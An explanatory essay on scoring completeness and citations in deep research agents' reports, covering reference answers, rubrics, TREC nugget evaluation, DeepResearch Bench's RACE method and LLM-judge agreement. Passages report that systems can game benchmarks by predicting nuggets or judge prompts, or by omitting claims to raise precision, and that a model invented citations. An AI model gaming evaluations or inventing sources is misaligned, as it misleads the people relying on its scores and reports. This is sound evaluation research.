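# Scoring completeness and citations in open-ended AI research reports

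## Why a reference answer cannot score an open research question

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web in many steps and writes a cited report to answer a question. Google launched one in late 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI soon released their own. People use these agents for market analyses, policy briefs, literature reviews and household purchases. To compare them, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, or queries, with a method for scoring the answers. Scoring is the difficult part when the answer is a long report. Evaluators mostly want to know whether the report is complete, meaning it contains what a good answer should, and whether the pages it cites support its claims.

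The agent uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write, reason over what it has read and operate tools such as a search engine. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into four parts. The model breaks the query into smaller questions, searches for pages and filters them, keeps a store of findings that it revises and prunes, and writes an answer that cites its sources. The parts run in a loop, so a page found late can make the agent plan again. The output is long. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity query ten times and got reports with a median of 5,292 words and 79 different web addresses.

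### Three kinds of query

Some queries have a single answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023), a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, asks how many patients a US government website lists for a particular 2018 acne trial, and the answer is 90. Other queries have a list as their answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee et al., 2026) asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85% in World Bank data for 2023. Still other queries call for a synthesis, such as whether a city of half a million people should charge drivers to enter its centre. To answer one of these, the agent has to choose which considerations matter, find evidence on each, deal with conflicting sources and come to a view.

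These kinds of question differ in what an evaluator can write down beforehand. For the acne trial it is a value, for the countries it is a set, and for the congestion charge there is neither. Difficulty does not separate them, since a single obscure number can take longer to find than the material for a decent policy brief. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Characterizing Deep Research* that breadth of search defines deep research better than length of output does.

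### Marking against a known answer

Under GAIA's instructions, the model must finish with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. A short script removes formatting differences and marks the answer right only if it matches the single stored reference answer, so "91" earns nothing when the reference answer is "90".

The human labour comes earlier, in writing and checking the questions. Two further annotators answer each new question independently, and it enters the benchmark only if their answers match its author's. About 68% of the questions passed as first written, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question takes about two hours of annotator time in total. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. *Memento* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the top system on the leaderboard's validation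 questions scored 87.88%, with three attempts at each question. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) describes scores on such single-fact benchmarks as largely saturated, meaning they are too near the top to tell the best agents apart.

A list needs a little more arithmetic. Let S be the set of items that the agent submits and G the complete set of correct ones. Gupta and colleagues compute:

- precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of submitted items that are correct
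- recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of correct items that the agent found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose eight countries meet the conditions and the agent names ten, six of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall 75% and its F1 about 67%. Padding the list with guesses may raise recall but lowers precision. The best agent in the test, Google's, had an average F1 of 81.9% and returned exactly the right set for 66.1% of the queries.

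The denominator of recall is |G|, the size of the complete correct list. Gupta and colleagues are justified in using it because reviewers researched each answer independently, without seeing the stored one, and because the queries point to dated or static sources.

### Where a synthesis breaks the method

Two good reports on one question can have little in common. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which traditional dishes use an ingredient. Two people can name different dishes and answer equally well. Answering a policy question consists largely of choices like this. To measure how far the choices diverge in practice, Pykälä and Kaski extracted the named entities (organisations, products, attack groups and so on) from each of their ten reports and computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair,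 which is the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either. The median was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for cited addresses.

A typical report in that experiment named 162 entities, so a similarity of 0.12 means that two reports shared about 35. If one of them is used as the reference answer, the other has a recall of roughly 21%, even though the same agent wrote both from the same prompt within a short time. Nobody graded the ten reports, so the low overlap does not prove that all ten were good, and one agent on one query is limited evidence. The reports agreed most on geopolitical actors and attack groups, which are few, and hardly at all on security products and techniques, which are numerous. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes markedly different reports from repeated use of one prompt in the tools of Google,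 Anthropic and OpenAI.

Recall has a deeper problem. We can say that a report covers 70% of the relevant facts only if we know how many relevant facts there are, and for a synthesis we don't. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "infeasible" to define the complete set for long open-domain answers, and measures recall against a chosen number K instead. A response with K supported facts then gets full recall, regardless of which facts they are. One earlier method set the target at the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so the target changed with the models. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the right number depends on the query, the level of detail requested and the reader's need, and that it cannot be determined from model behaviour alone.

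Their own remedy is to retrieve documents on the query, extract facts from them, have a language model rate each fact for relevance and salience, and use the top-ranked facts as the denominator. This is an improvement because the denominator now consists of particular facts, but which facts it includes is still a choice. Retrieving more documents or lowering the cut-off for importance can change every report's recall even though the reports stay the same. An evaluator also can't count on reaching the full set by collecting more reports. As Pykälä and Kaski combined their ten reports one by one, the number of distinct entities grew almost linearly for most types, with no sign of levelling off at the tenth.

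The right content also changes with time. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) inserts the evaluation date into queries that ask for developments "up to the present", and notes that such queries have no fixed ground truth. If the reference report was written in March, a report that mentions an April court ruling gets no credit for it, and a strict comparison might penalise it. The answers to checkable queries can change too. Naming a year or a version of a page mostly prevents this, though Mialon and colleagues still expected GAIA to decay as pages vanished. Search results are less stable than the facts. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same search gave noticeably different results when repeated within a short interval, and that the difference was larger after a week.

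A reference answer also cannot detect a correct conclusion that rests on a bad source. GAIA does not score the path to an answer, and Gupta and colleagues concede that their scoring cannot tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. This is tolerable for an enrolment figure, but a council that acts on a report needs citations so that it can check the claims. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* counted three invented references in three runs of Google's Gemini, one of them with a made-up preprint number. A sensible recommendation that cites an invented source would match a reference answer perfectly but lack support. A claim has support when the content of the page it cites is sufficient evidence for it. Java and colleagues include a mild form of this requirement in their scoring by giving a claim no credit if it is wrong or if all the sub-claims beneath it are wrong.

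### Two reports on one question

Suppose a city council asks whether to introduce a congestion charge, and two competent analysts each write a report that makes ten true, relevant and well-sourced points. Three of these points appear in both reports.

| Where the points appear | Points |
|---|---|
| Both reports (3) | fall in traffic; burden on low-income drivers; cost of running the scheme |
| Report A only (7) | net revenue over ten years; price by hour of day; traffic displaced to the boundary; extra buses needed; shop takings; delivery firms; exemptions |
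| Report B only (7) | air quality; road injuries; noise; the council's legal powers; public support before and after; privacy of number-plate records; a parking levy as an alternative |

Take report A as the reference report, the standard of comparison for the others. Report B covers three of its ten points and scores 30%. Take B as the reference and A scores 30%. The number measures resemblance to whichever analyst happened to go first. (DeepResearch Bench, a 100-query benchmark from 2025, also scores reports against a reference report, though with a more elaborate method than counting shared points.)

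Pooling the two reports gives a reference of 10 + 10 − 3 = 17 points, of which each report covers ten, or 59%. This is fairer, since equally good reports now tie. But a reader could take 59% to mean that each analyst left out two fifths of what the council needed, when the council may have wanted only ten points. The score also depends on which reports are in the pool. A third report that makes the three shared points and seven good new ones scores 3/17, or 18%. If that report is added to the pool, the total rises to 24 and all three reports score 42%, so A and B lose 17 percentage points even though their text hasn't changed. The pool also gives noise the same weight as the fall in traffic, and any mistake either analyst had made would have become part of the standard.

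Asking which of two reports is better requires no reference answer, but the council would not learn whether either report was good. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* that such comparisons can rank models, but the scores depend on which models take part and give no absolute measure of quality.

### What fact-checking misses

An evaluator might instead split each report into claims, look each one up, and compute factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. Reports A and B both score 100%, and report A would still score 100% if nine of its ten points were deleted, because an omitted point leaves no claim to count. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research, therefore treats the factuality of a report's claims and its coverage of the necessary information as complementary questions.

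Precision can even reward omission, because each further claim is another chance to be wrong. If an evaluator ranks reports by precision alone, the easiest way to rank higher is to write less. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that precision in the biographies it examined fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500.

GAMUT, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, shows how much a check for contradictions alone can miss. It has 1,813 everyday questions about photographed objects, each with a human-verified list of checks on what a complete answer should contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 58.7%, but left 29.2% of the checks unaddressed and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted only 2.6%, the fewest of the fourteen models, but left 38.6% unaddressed and scored 53.1% overall. Ranking the two by contradictions alone would have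 reversed their order. These questions call for a few paragraphs rather than a research report, so the percentages do not carry over to deep research agents, but checking only for contradictions would miss omissions in their reports too.

### The case for checkable queries

Some researchers respond by asking only questions whose answers they can establish in advance, and they make a good case for it. Java and colleagues call the assessment of a detailed report "inherently subjective" because it mixes style with substance. They separate gathering claims from writing them up, and score only the claims. They also build many of their 100 queries backwards from existing datasets, which makes it easier to replace queries that leak or go out of date. These checkable questions still seem hard, since OpenAI's agent had the highest average F1 at 0.55, and scores in individual categories ranged from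 0.02 to 0.72.

Checkable queries also take less time to prepare. A GAIA question takes two hours, whereas LiveResearchBench's 100 queries and their checklists took at least 1,500 hours, or about fifteen per query, and the reports still need marking afterwards. The outcome is also hard to dispute, because a company whose agent answered "91" cannot attribute its score to the marker's taste. And since only the final answer counts, differences in wording between runs do not affect the score.

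Whoever writes a checkable query has already chosen what the agent should look for. Someone could turn the congestion charge into twenty such queries, on the fall in traffic in one named city, the running costs in another, and so on. An agent might answer all twenty correctly and still never mention low-income drivers when it writes the report itself. The queries don't measure whether it can decide what belongs in the report, give each consideration due weight, handle conflicting evidence and draw a conclusion that follows. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) goes further, arguing without measurements that agents which excel on short-answer benchmarks may be ineffective at research. That claim needs testing, because if the two abilities were correlated closely enough, checkable queries would be an adequate and easier substitute, and there would be much less need to score reports.

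### Scoring by requirements

Many evaluators of syntheses replace the reference answer with a rubric, a list of requirements for one query. Each requirement is a criterion. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, sets a sensible standard for writing one: another professional in the same field, with no experience of the particular niche, should be able to mark reports correctly with it. The measure of completeness is then the coverage score, the weighted share of criteria that a report meets:

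coverage score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the congestion charge, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to the fall in traffic, 3 to low-income drivers, 2 to running costs, and 2 to "at least two effects on residents or businesses". The last criterion follows Chen and colleagues, who set a threshold where any of several items will do. Report A meets it by covering shops and delivery firms, and report B by covering air quality and noise. Both score 10/10, so two different but equally good answers tie. If the rubric adds a criterion of weight 2 on the council's legal powers, which report A omits, A drops to 10/12, or 83%. The denominator is still a choice, but a person has made it openly, criterion by criterion, and others can argue with it. *Thomson* includes helpful but not required criteria in the denominator only to the extent that the report addresses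 them, so leaving one out does not lower the score.

People are slow to mark thousands of words against dozens of criteria, so most benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a report meets a criterion or a page supports a claim. These judges work best on narrow questions. When Wang, Ming and colleagues asked leading models for one overall rating of a report, the ratings agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time. The models tended to form a favourable impression and then overlook errors.

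Any such score also raises doubts about its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the score stays the same when the queries, judges or runs change. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 235B, scores rose by roughly 4 to 11 points but the order of the models barely changed, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after. A word count, for example, is perfectly reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of completeness. Choosing queries can involve a trade-off between reliability and validity. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses expert-written criteria and includes some deliberately underspecified queries, whereas *DRACO* (2026) keeps only tasks on which several experts would agree about what a good answer looks like. That filter should make the scores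 more reliable, but it may also remove the contested questions, perhaps including the congestion charge, on which a council would most want a report.

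## TREC 2024: counting the facts an answer should contain

The simplest kind of rubric is a list of facts that a good answer should contain, each written as a short statement called a nugget. Evaluators measure completeness by counting the nuggets in an answer. Probably the most careful test of this method took place at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where the US standards institute NIST has compared search systems for more than thirty years. In 2024 TREC ran a shared competition, called a track, on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves passages from a collection and a language model writes a cited answer from them.

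In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) trace nuggets to a 2003 TREC competition for questions that asked for a definition or description. A year later, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau developed the pyramid method, a similar approach for summaries. Several people summarise the same texts, and a fact gets more weight the more of their summaries contain it. The few facts that everyone mentions form the top of the pyramid. The 2024 track kept the 2003 weighting, which has only two levels.

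The 301 queries in TREC 2024 came from Bing's search logs and included one about why cancer rates are higher on the east coast. The systems searched a fixed collection of 113 million web passages and could write at most 400 words per answer, so their answers were less than a tenth as long as the reports that Pykälä and Kaski collected from Google's agent.

### From passages to a score

An assessor or a language model first grades the relevance of the passages that the competing systems retrieved for a query, and keeps every passage that is at least related to it. GPT-4o then reads these passages in batches and revises a running list of up to 30 nuggets, each no more than twelve words long. In a second pass, it marks a nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if the fact is worth having but not essential. The twenty most important nuggets make up the final list.

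To score an answer, GPT-4o compares it with the list and labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The labels depend only on whether the answer contains the fact, regardless of citations. GPT-4o matches by meaning, so an answer can get credit for a nugget without using any of the same words.

People can take over any of these steps. For 36 queries, NIST's assessors edited a list GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per query. For another 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took two and a half hours each. The same assessor then labelled the answers without seeing any model output.

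The track's main measure is the strict vital score:

strict vital score = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade (the Atlantic exchange of European goods, enslaved Africans and American crops). Here are five of the nuggets, with the automatic labels for one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | supported |
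| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | not supported |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly supported |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | supported |
| Rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly supported |

The answer fully contains two of the four vital nuggets, so it scores 2/4, or 50%. The partial label for firearms earns nothing, and the last nugget isn't counted. With the same labels, a strict count of all five nuggets gives 2/5, or 40%, and half credit for partial labels raises that to 3/5, or 60%.

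The answer contained four of the nine vital nuggets on the complete automatic list, or 44%. An assessor using an edited list credited the same answer with one of six, or 17%. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print both lists, so we can see where the gap comes from. The assessor's list included as vital that rulers encouraged European traders to come to their ports, a fact missing from the automatic list. The assessor gave the answer full credit for the nugget on firearms but rated that nugget "okay" rather than vital, so it did not count toward the score. Both lists include an identically worded vital nugget saying that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. GPT-4o gave the answer full credit for this nugget, while the assessor gave it none, because the answer mentions transport to the coast but no forts.

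### Ranking systems and judging single answers

A gap like this matters less for ranking systems if it affects them all about equally. To find out whether it does, NIST's assessors marked 45 runs by hand, a run being one system's answers to the whole query set. The researchers then compared the manual ranking with the automatic one using Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of runs and checks whether both rankings put the same run ahead:

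tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. In their first report, Pradeep and colleagues found a tau of 0.783 over the 21 queries then complete. Ties aside, this means the two methods agreed on the order of about 89% of the 990 pairs formed by the 45 runs and disagreed on a little over 100.

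The final tau values, from April 2025, are 0.887 for the 36 queries with edited lists and 0.727 for the 20 queries with lists that assessors wrote from scratch. Part of the difference comes from the number of queries, since tau for the edited lists fell to 0.826 on a subset of 20. (A later section covers the error bars for so few queries.) Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may be due to anchoring. An assessor who edits a machine's draft is likely to keep much of it, so the human standard already contains some of the machine's output. I would therefore treat 0.727 as the fairer measure of full automation, even though it is based on fewer queries.

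Agreement on single queries is much weaker. With the edited lists, tau calculated separately for each query averaged only 0.490, so roughly one pair of runs in four was ranked in opposite order. Averaging over many queries hides this because a list that underrates a system on one query may overrate it on the next, and because a model that grades every system equally strictly leaves their order unchanged. Pradeep and colleagues call their framework "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". This is a serious limit for anyone who, like the city council, wants to know whether one particular report is complete.

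Automating only the labelling helps. When GPT-4o labelled answers against the lists that people had edited, the average tau per query rose from 0.490 to 0.662, and the share of reversed pairs fell from about a quarter to a sixth. This looks like the best trade-off between agreement and human effort among the designs, because it automates the step that must be repeated for every answer and leaves assessors to prepare one list per query.

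We can't tell how bad 0.490 is, because only one assessor labelled each answer and we don't know how often two would have disagreed. If two assessors would also have reversed a quarter of the pairs, the automatic method would be about as good as a second assessor.

### Longer queries in 2025

The 2025 queries were closer to what people ask a deep research agent. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 queries, each two or three sentences long, that an automated process generated from clusters of related queries. One asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Answers were still limited to 400 words.

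The organisers also scored answers on the share of sub-topics they covered. They divided each query into sub-topics (nine for the sports query), linked every nugget to one of them, and counted a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. The best hand-marked run covered 70% of the sub-topics but only 39% of the vital nuggets. A run can therefore cover most sub-topics and still omit most of the facts that assessors thought essential, although 400 words may not have been enough to include them all.

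NIST's assessors marked 20 runs by hand, on 22 of the queries. The published scores imply a tau of about 0.82 between the fully manual and fully automatic strict vital scores, in line with 2024. But much of that agreement comes from telling weak systems from strong ones, and someone choosing between leading agents would face a harder comparison. Among the eight runs with the highest manual scores, tau is only about 0.5, and the run that ranked third by hand ranked seventh of the eight automatically.

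The automatic labels were also stricter than the assessors' in 2024 but more lenient in 2025. In 2024, on the same edited lists, assessors labelled 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported and GPT-4o labelled 27.2%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 did the labelling, and all 20 runs scored higher by machine than by hand, with averages of about 34% and 25%. A correction based on the 2024 figures would have pushed the 2025 automatic scores even further above the manual ones. TREC has since set up a separate task, TREC Auto-Judge, in which teams submit automatic scores for competing systems so that the organisers can study the strengths and weaknesses of LLM judges.

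### What a list of nuggets leaves out

A fact can become a nugget only if it appears in a passage that the systems retrieved and that an assessor or a model judged relevant. If no such passage on congestion charging discussed the privacy of number-plate records, a report that raised the issue would get no credit for it. For the slave-trade query, one retrieved passage mentioned African rulers who refused to cooperate, but NIST's assessor graded it as irrelevant. None of the printed nugget lists includes refusal or opposition, so the answer got no credit for mentioning them.

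As with the fact lists of Jafari and colleagues, the choice of passages can also move the whole score. In 2025 one run from the University of Tokyo had a strict vital score of 55% when models drew up the nuggets from passages that people had judged relevant. When models judged the relevance too, the same answers scored 41%. (DRBench Pro's developers face a similar choice when they derive criteria from whole articles.)

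The count also doesn't measure how well an answer synthesises the facts. An answer that listed every vital nugget in disconnected sentences would score 100%, the same as a well-argued essay with the same facts. Some judgements are on the list because the sources make them, such as the claim that rulers' involvement was crucial for the scale of the trade. A conclusion that a writer reaches by weighing several sources against each other is much less likely to be included. The council's report could therefore get a perfect score for containing every expected fact about traffic, costs and low-income drivers, even if its recommendation didn't follow from them.

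The nugget score doesn't penalize false statements or bad citations, though TREC's assessors examine citations separately. The two measures can give very different results. In 2025, a simple system that stitched together retrieved text and then refined it came last of the 20 hand-marked runs on vital nuggets, with 6%, but had the highest citation precision, at 84% with half credit for partial support. The run that came first on nuggets had a citation precision of 36%. One team's abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) describes a refinement step that raised its system's citation precision from 58% to 69% and left the automatic nugget score unchanged at 35%.

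Longer answers tended to score higher in 2024, which is unsurprising because extra sentences can gain credit for nuggets but never lose it. Pradeep and colleagues also found large differences between answers of the same length, so the score did not measure length alone. TREC's word limit restricted padding, but deep research agents usually have no such limit. An evaluator who applied the same score to their reports would need to set a limit or report length alongside the score.

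A developer who knows how the nuggets are made can also design a system to match them. *Insider Knowledge*, a 2026 paper, shows that a system can reach near-perfect scores when its developers have the nuggets or the judge's prompts, or can predict them. The experiment used a modified version of Crucible, which drafts its own nuggets from retrieved documents and writes its answer around them. Crucible's ordinary entries at TREC 2025 had strict vital scores of only 20% to 27% on the edited lists, while the best runs reached 50%. Guessing the nuggets was evidently difficult that year, but it should become easier as developers and evaluators start using the same models to draft them.

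## DeepResearch Bench: scoring a report against another report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) judges a report's analysis as well as its facts by having a language model score the whole report alongside a second report on the same query. Developers still submit new agents to the benchmark's leaderboard, where the best scores are around 56. On this scale, a 56 means the agent's report was clearly better than the one it was compared with.

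### Where the tasks come from

Du and colleagues began with 96,147 anonymised queries to a chatbot with web search. They defined a deep research task as one that needs several rounds of searching, some analysis and a full report. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to select the 44,019 queries that fitted this definition and sort them into 22 fields. According to the *DeepResearch Bench* project page, the two largest fields were science and technology, and business and finance. The team then scaled this distribution down to 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

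The logs determined only how many tasks each field received. Experts with a doctorate or more than five years' experience wrote the tasks, and the team screened them for quality, clarity and complexity. The tasks were meant to test the agents' limits, so they are probably harder than most of what people type into a chatbot. The 100 tasks cover 22 fields, an average of four or five per field, or about two per field in each language. Every system scored below its own average on the Chinese transport questions, which Du and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of those particular questions.

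### How RACE marks a report

The scoring method, RACE, is a reference-based evaluation with adaptive criteria and dynamic weighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the original judge. A model removes the citations before the judge scores the report, because long citation formats can distort the marks. RACE therefore can't distinguish a well-sourced report from one with invented sources, so the benchmark scores citations with a separate measure, FACT.

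The judge then reads the task and decides how much each of four dimensions should count:

- comprehensiveness, meaning that the report covers the key areas and omits nothing important
- depth of analysis
- instruction-following
- readability

It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. The judge's prompt includes an example task about whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, with dimension weights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.

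Next, the judge writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1. For a task on how remote work affects commercial property in US cities, the prompt's sample criteria for comprehensiveness include the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (0.20) and the differences between cities (0.15). Unlike nuggets, these criteria are topics rather than facts, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether the report covers each one well enough.

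Finally, the judge reads the report and the reference report together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A mark of 4 to 6 means average, and 8 to 10 means excellent. Suppose the judge scores a report on the congestion charge using the weights from the charging-station example, and the marks within each dimension average as follows.

| Dimension | Weight | Target report | Reference report |
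|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 9 |
| Depth | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 6 |
| Weighted mark | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The final score is the target's share of the two marks:

final score = target / (target + reference)

Here the score is 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4 when multiplied by 100, as on the leaderboard. A report rated equal to the reference scores 50. A perfect 10 against a reference of 8.0 scores only 10 / 18, or 55.6. An agent's benchmark score is the average over its tasks.

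Du and colleagues added the reference report because models that marked one report at a time gave nearly all of them high marks. Under RACE, the judge marks both reports on the same criteria, so a report doesn't have to make the same points as the reference. When we used report A on the congestion charge as a checklist and counted shared points, report B scored 30%. With A as the reference under RACE, B should score about 50.

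### What a small gap means

In the original results, Google's agent scored 48.88 and OpenAI's scored 46.98. If the reference report's mark were 8.0 out of 10, the agents' marks would be about 7.65 and 7.09. Google's mark would be 8% higher than OpenAI's, although its score is only 4% higher. Near 50, the formula roughly halves any proportional difference between two marks. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences, and they liken RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. By their formula, however, a report that scores 45 received only 82% of the reference's mark (45/55).

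The compression is stronger above the reference than below it. If the reference scores 8.0, a report that scores two marks lower loses 7.1 points, while one that scores two marks higher gains 5.6.

The formula shrinks random variation in the marks along with differences in quality, so converting the scores back doesn't tell us whether a small gap would survive a second run. On instruction-following, OpenAI's agent led Google's by 49.27 to 49.18, a lead worth about 0.03 of a mark. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimensions are "somewhat decoupled". Apart from this reversal, the four agents came in the same order on all four dimensions, so it is hard to know whether the comprehensiveness score measures completeness or a general impression of quality.

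The reference report's mark can also change, because the judge marks it again alongside each target report and may be harsher on it when the target is stronger. An agent that improves its report could then gain twice, through a higher mark for its own report and a lower one for the reference.

### How well RACE agrees with people

To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise. The annotators scored reports by four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, with three assigned to each task. The four reports on each task form six pairs, which makes 300 pairs. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which a method prefers the same report as the experts.

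| Method | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| RACE | 71.33% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11% |
| Agreement among the experts | 68.44% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.56% |
| Plain prompt asking for one overall score | 58.89% |

Most of the improvement over the plain prompt comes from the criteria, since RACE without a reference is already almost eight points better. The reference adds nearly five more points, and the weights add almost nothing.

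Du and colleagues point out that RACE agrees with the experts more often than the experts agree with one another (68.44%). This comparison may not be fair because, according to their appendix, the human preference for each pair came from the average of the three experts' scores. An average is steadier than any single expert's scores and so easier to agree with, which would give RACE an advantage. The paper doesn't explain how Du and colleagues calculated the experts' agreement.

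The published figures don't quite fit the appendix, though. With 300 pairs, agreement can only be a multiple of a third of a percentage point, such as 66.33% or 66.67%, so the reported 66.56% is impossible. All the figures in the table fit 900 comparisons. Du and colleagues may have compared RACE with each of the three experts separately, which would make the comparison fair, or they may have run the judge three times. Either way, RACE's lead is under three points, while a share of about 71% from 300 pairs has a margin of error of roughly five points even if the pairs are independent, which pairs from the same task are not.

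The paper also reports a correlation of 99.54, where 100 is perfect, between RACE's average score for each agent and the experts', but this is based on only four agents. In the main results, two of the agents are well ahead of the other two, so a method can get a high correlation by doing little more than separating the top two from the bottom two. If we swap Google's published RACE score with OpenAI's, and Perplexity's with Grok's, the new scores still correlate with the old at 84, even though the order within each close pair is reversed. The plain prompt reaches a correlation of 98.89 with the experts while disagreeing with them on two in five pairs of reports.

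For single tasks, the correlation between RACE and the experts averages only 60.24. Du and colleagues calculated this after dropping 13 of the 50 tasks, where the experts' marks varied more for the same report than between reports. As at TREC, averaging over many queries hides a lot of disagreement about individual reports.

The human scores also have limits. Annotators spent about 22 minutes on each report (an hour and a half per set of four), while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. The study also included no English reports, which make up half the benchmark.

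### A second test on the same reports

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven other models as judges on the same 200 Chinese reports. They ran one model both with and without extended reasoning, making eight set-ups. Average agreement with the experts was 55% with a plain prompt and 71% with criteria, where all eight set-ups fell between 69% and 72%. This supports the main idea of RACE and suggests that the choice of judge matters little once the judge has criteria.

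The results for the reference report are less favourable. Adding one to the criteria lowered the average from 71% to 70%, so the original study's gain of nearly five points did not recur. That gain may depend on the judge or on details of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini had the best result, 75%, with both criteria and a reference, while the far more capable GPT-5.2 scored 70%.

Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts on only 38% of pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin, probably because of ties. If a judge gives both reports 8 out of 10, it gets no credit unless the experts tied them too. Averaging marks over many criteria makes ties rare, so part of the advantage of using criteria may come from the finer scale.

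Chen and colleagues also collected 640 reports of their own, in Chinese and English, and kept the tables, figures and layout that the older set lacks. Average agreement with criteria was only 48% on these, so we should be careful about applying the 71% to other reports, including the English half of DeepResearch Bench.

In one of their cases, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A judge that scores coverage of broad topics can easily overrate a report like this, because it does cover many topics.

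### Is the benchmark circular?

In the original set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and scored the reports. Google's Gemini agent wrote the reference reports and also ranked first, so Gemini may have been rewarding its own style.

Du and colleagues also tried other judges. Agreement with the experts was 68.11% for OpenAI's o3, 70.89% for its smaller o4-mini, 70.78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 71.33% for Gemini, which cost about 13 cents per query. These figures justify the choice of Gemini on accuracy and price, but they don't answer the objection because they don't show which agent each judge ranked first.

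In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) later rescored the published reports with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The benchmark's organisers have since rescored the original agents with GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent built by the Chinese delivery company, reproduces the results.

| Agent | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
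|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 52.54 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 46.68 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 42.44 | 43.05 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 41.01 | 41.22 |

The agents rank in the same order under every judge. Both OpenAI judges gave Google's agent a larger lead over OpenAI's than Gemini did, so favouritism by the judge is a poor explanation for the ranking. The scores are less stable, since changing the judge moved the score of Google's agent by as much as 3.7 points, about twice its original lead over OpenAI's.

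The other half of the objection is harder to dismiss, because the reference reports are still the ones that Google's agent wrote in April 2025. The agent's entry in the original results dates from the same month, so its reports were compared with very similar ones, and we would expect any judge to score it near 50. A judge may also treat the reference as a model of a good report and mark down reports with a different structure or emphasis. Someone could test this by replacing the references with another agent's reports and checking whether the ranking holds, but neither rescoring included this test.

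The criteria may also still be the ones Gemini generated. The benchmark's code stores them in a data file, and the announcement of the new judge doesn't mention rewriting them. If they are unchanged and were too narrow for some task, every later judge has applied the same narrow standard.

### The present judge and the leading scores

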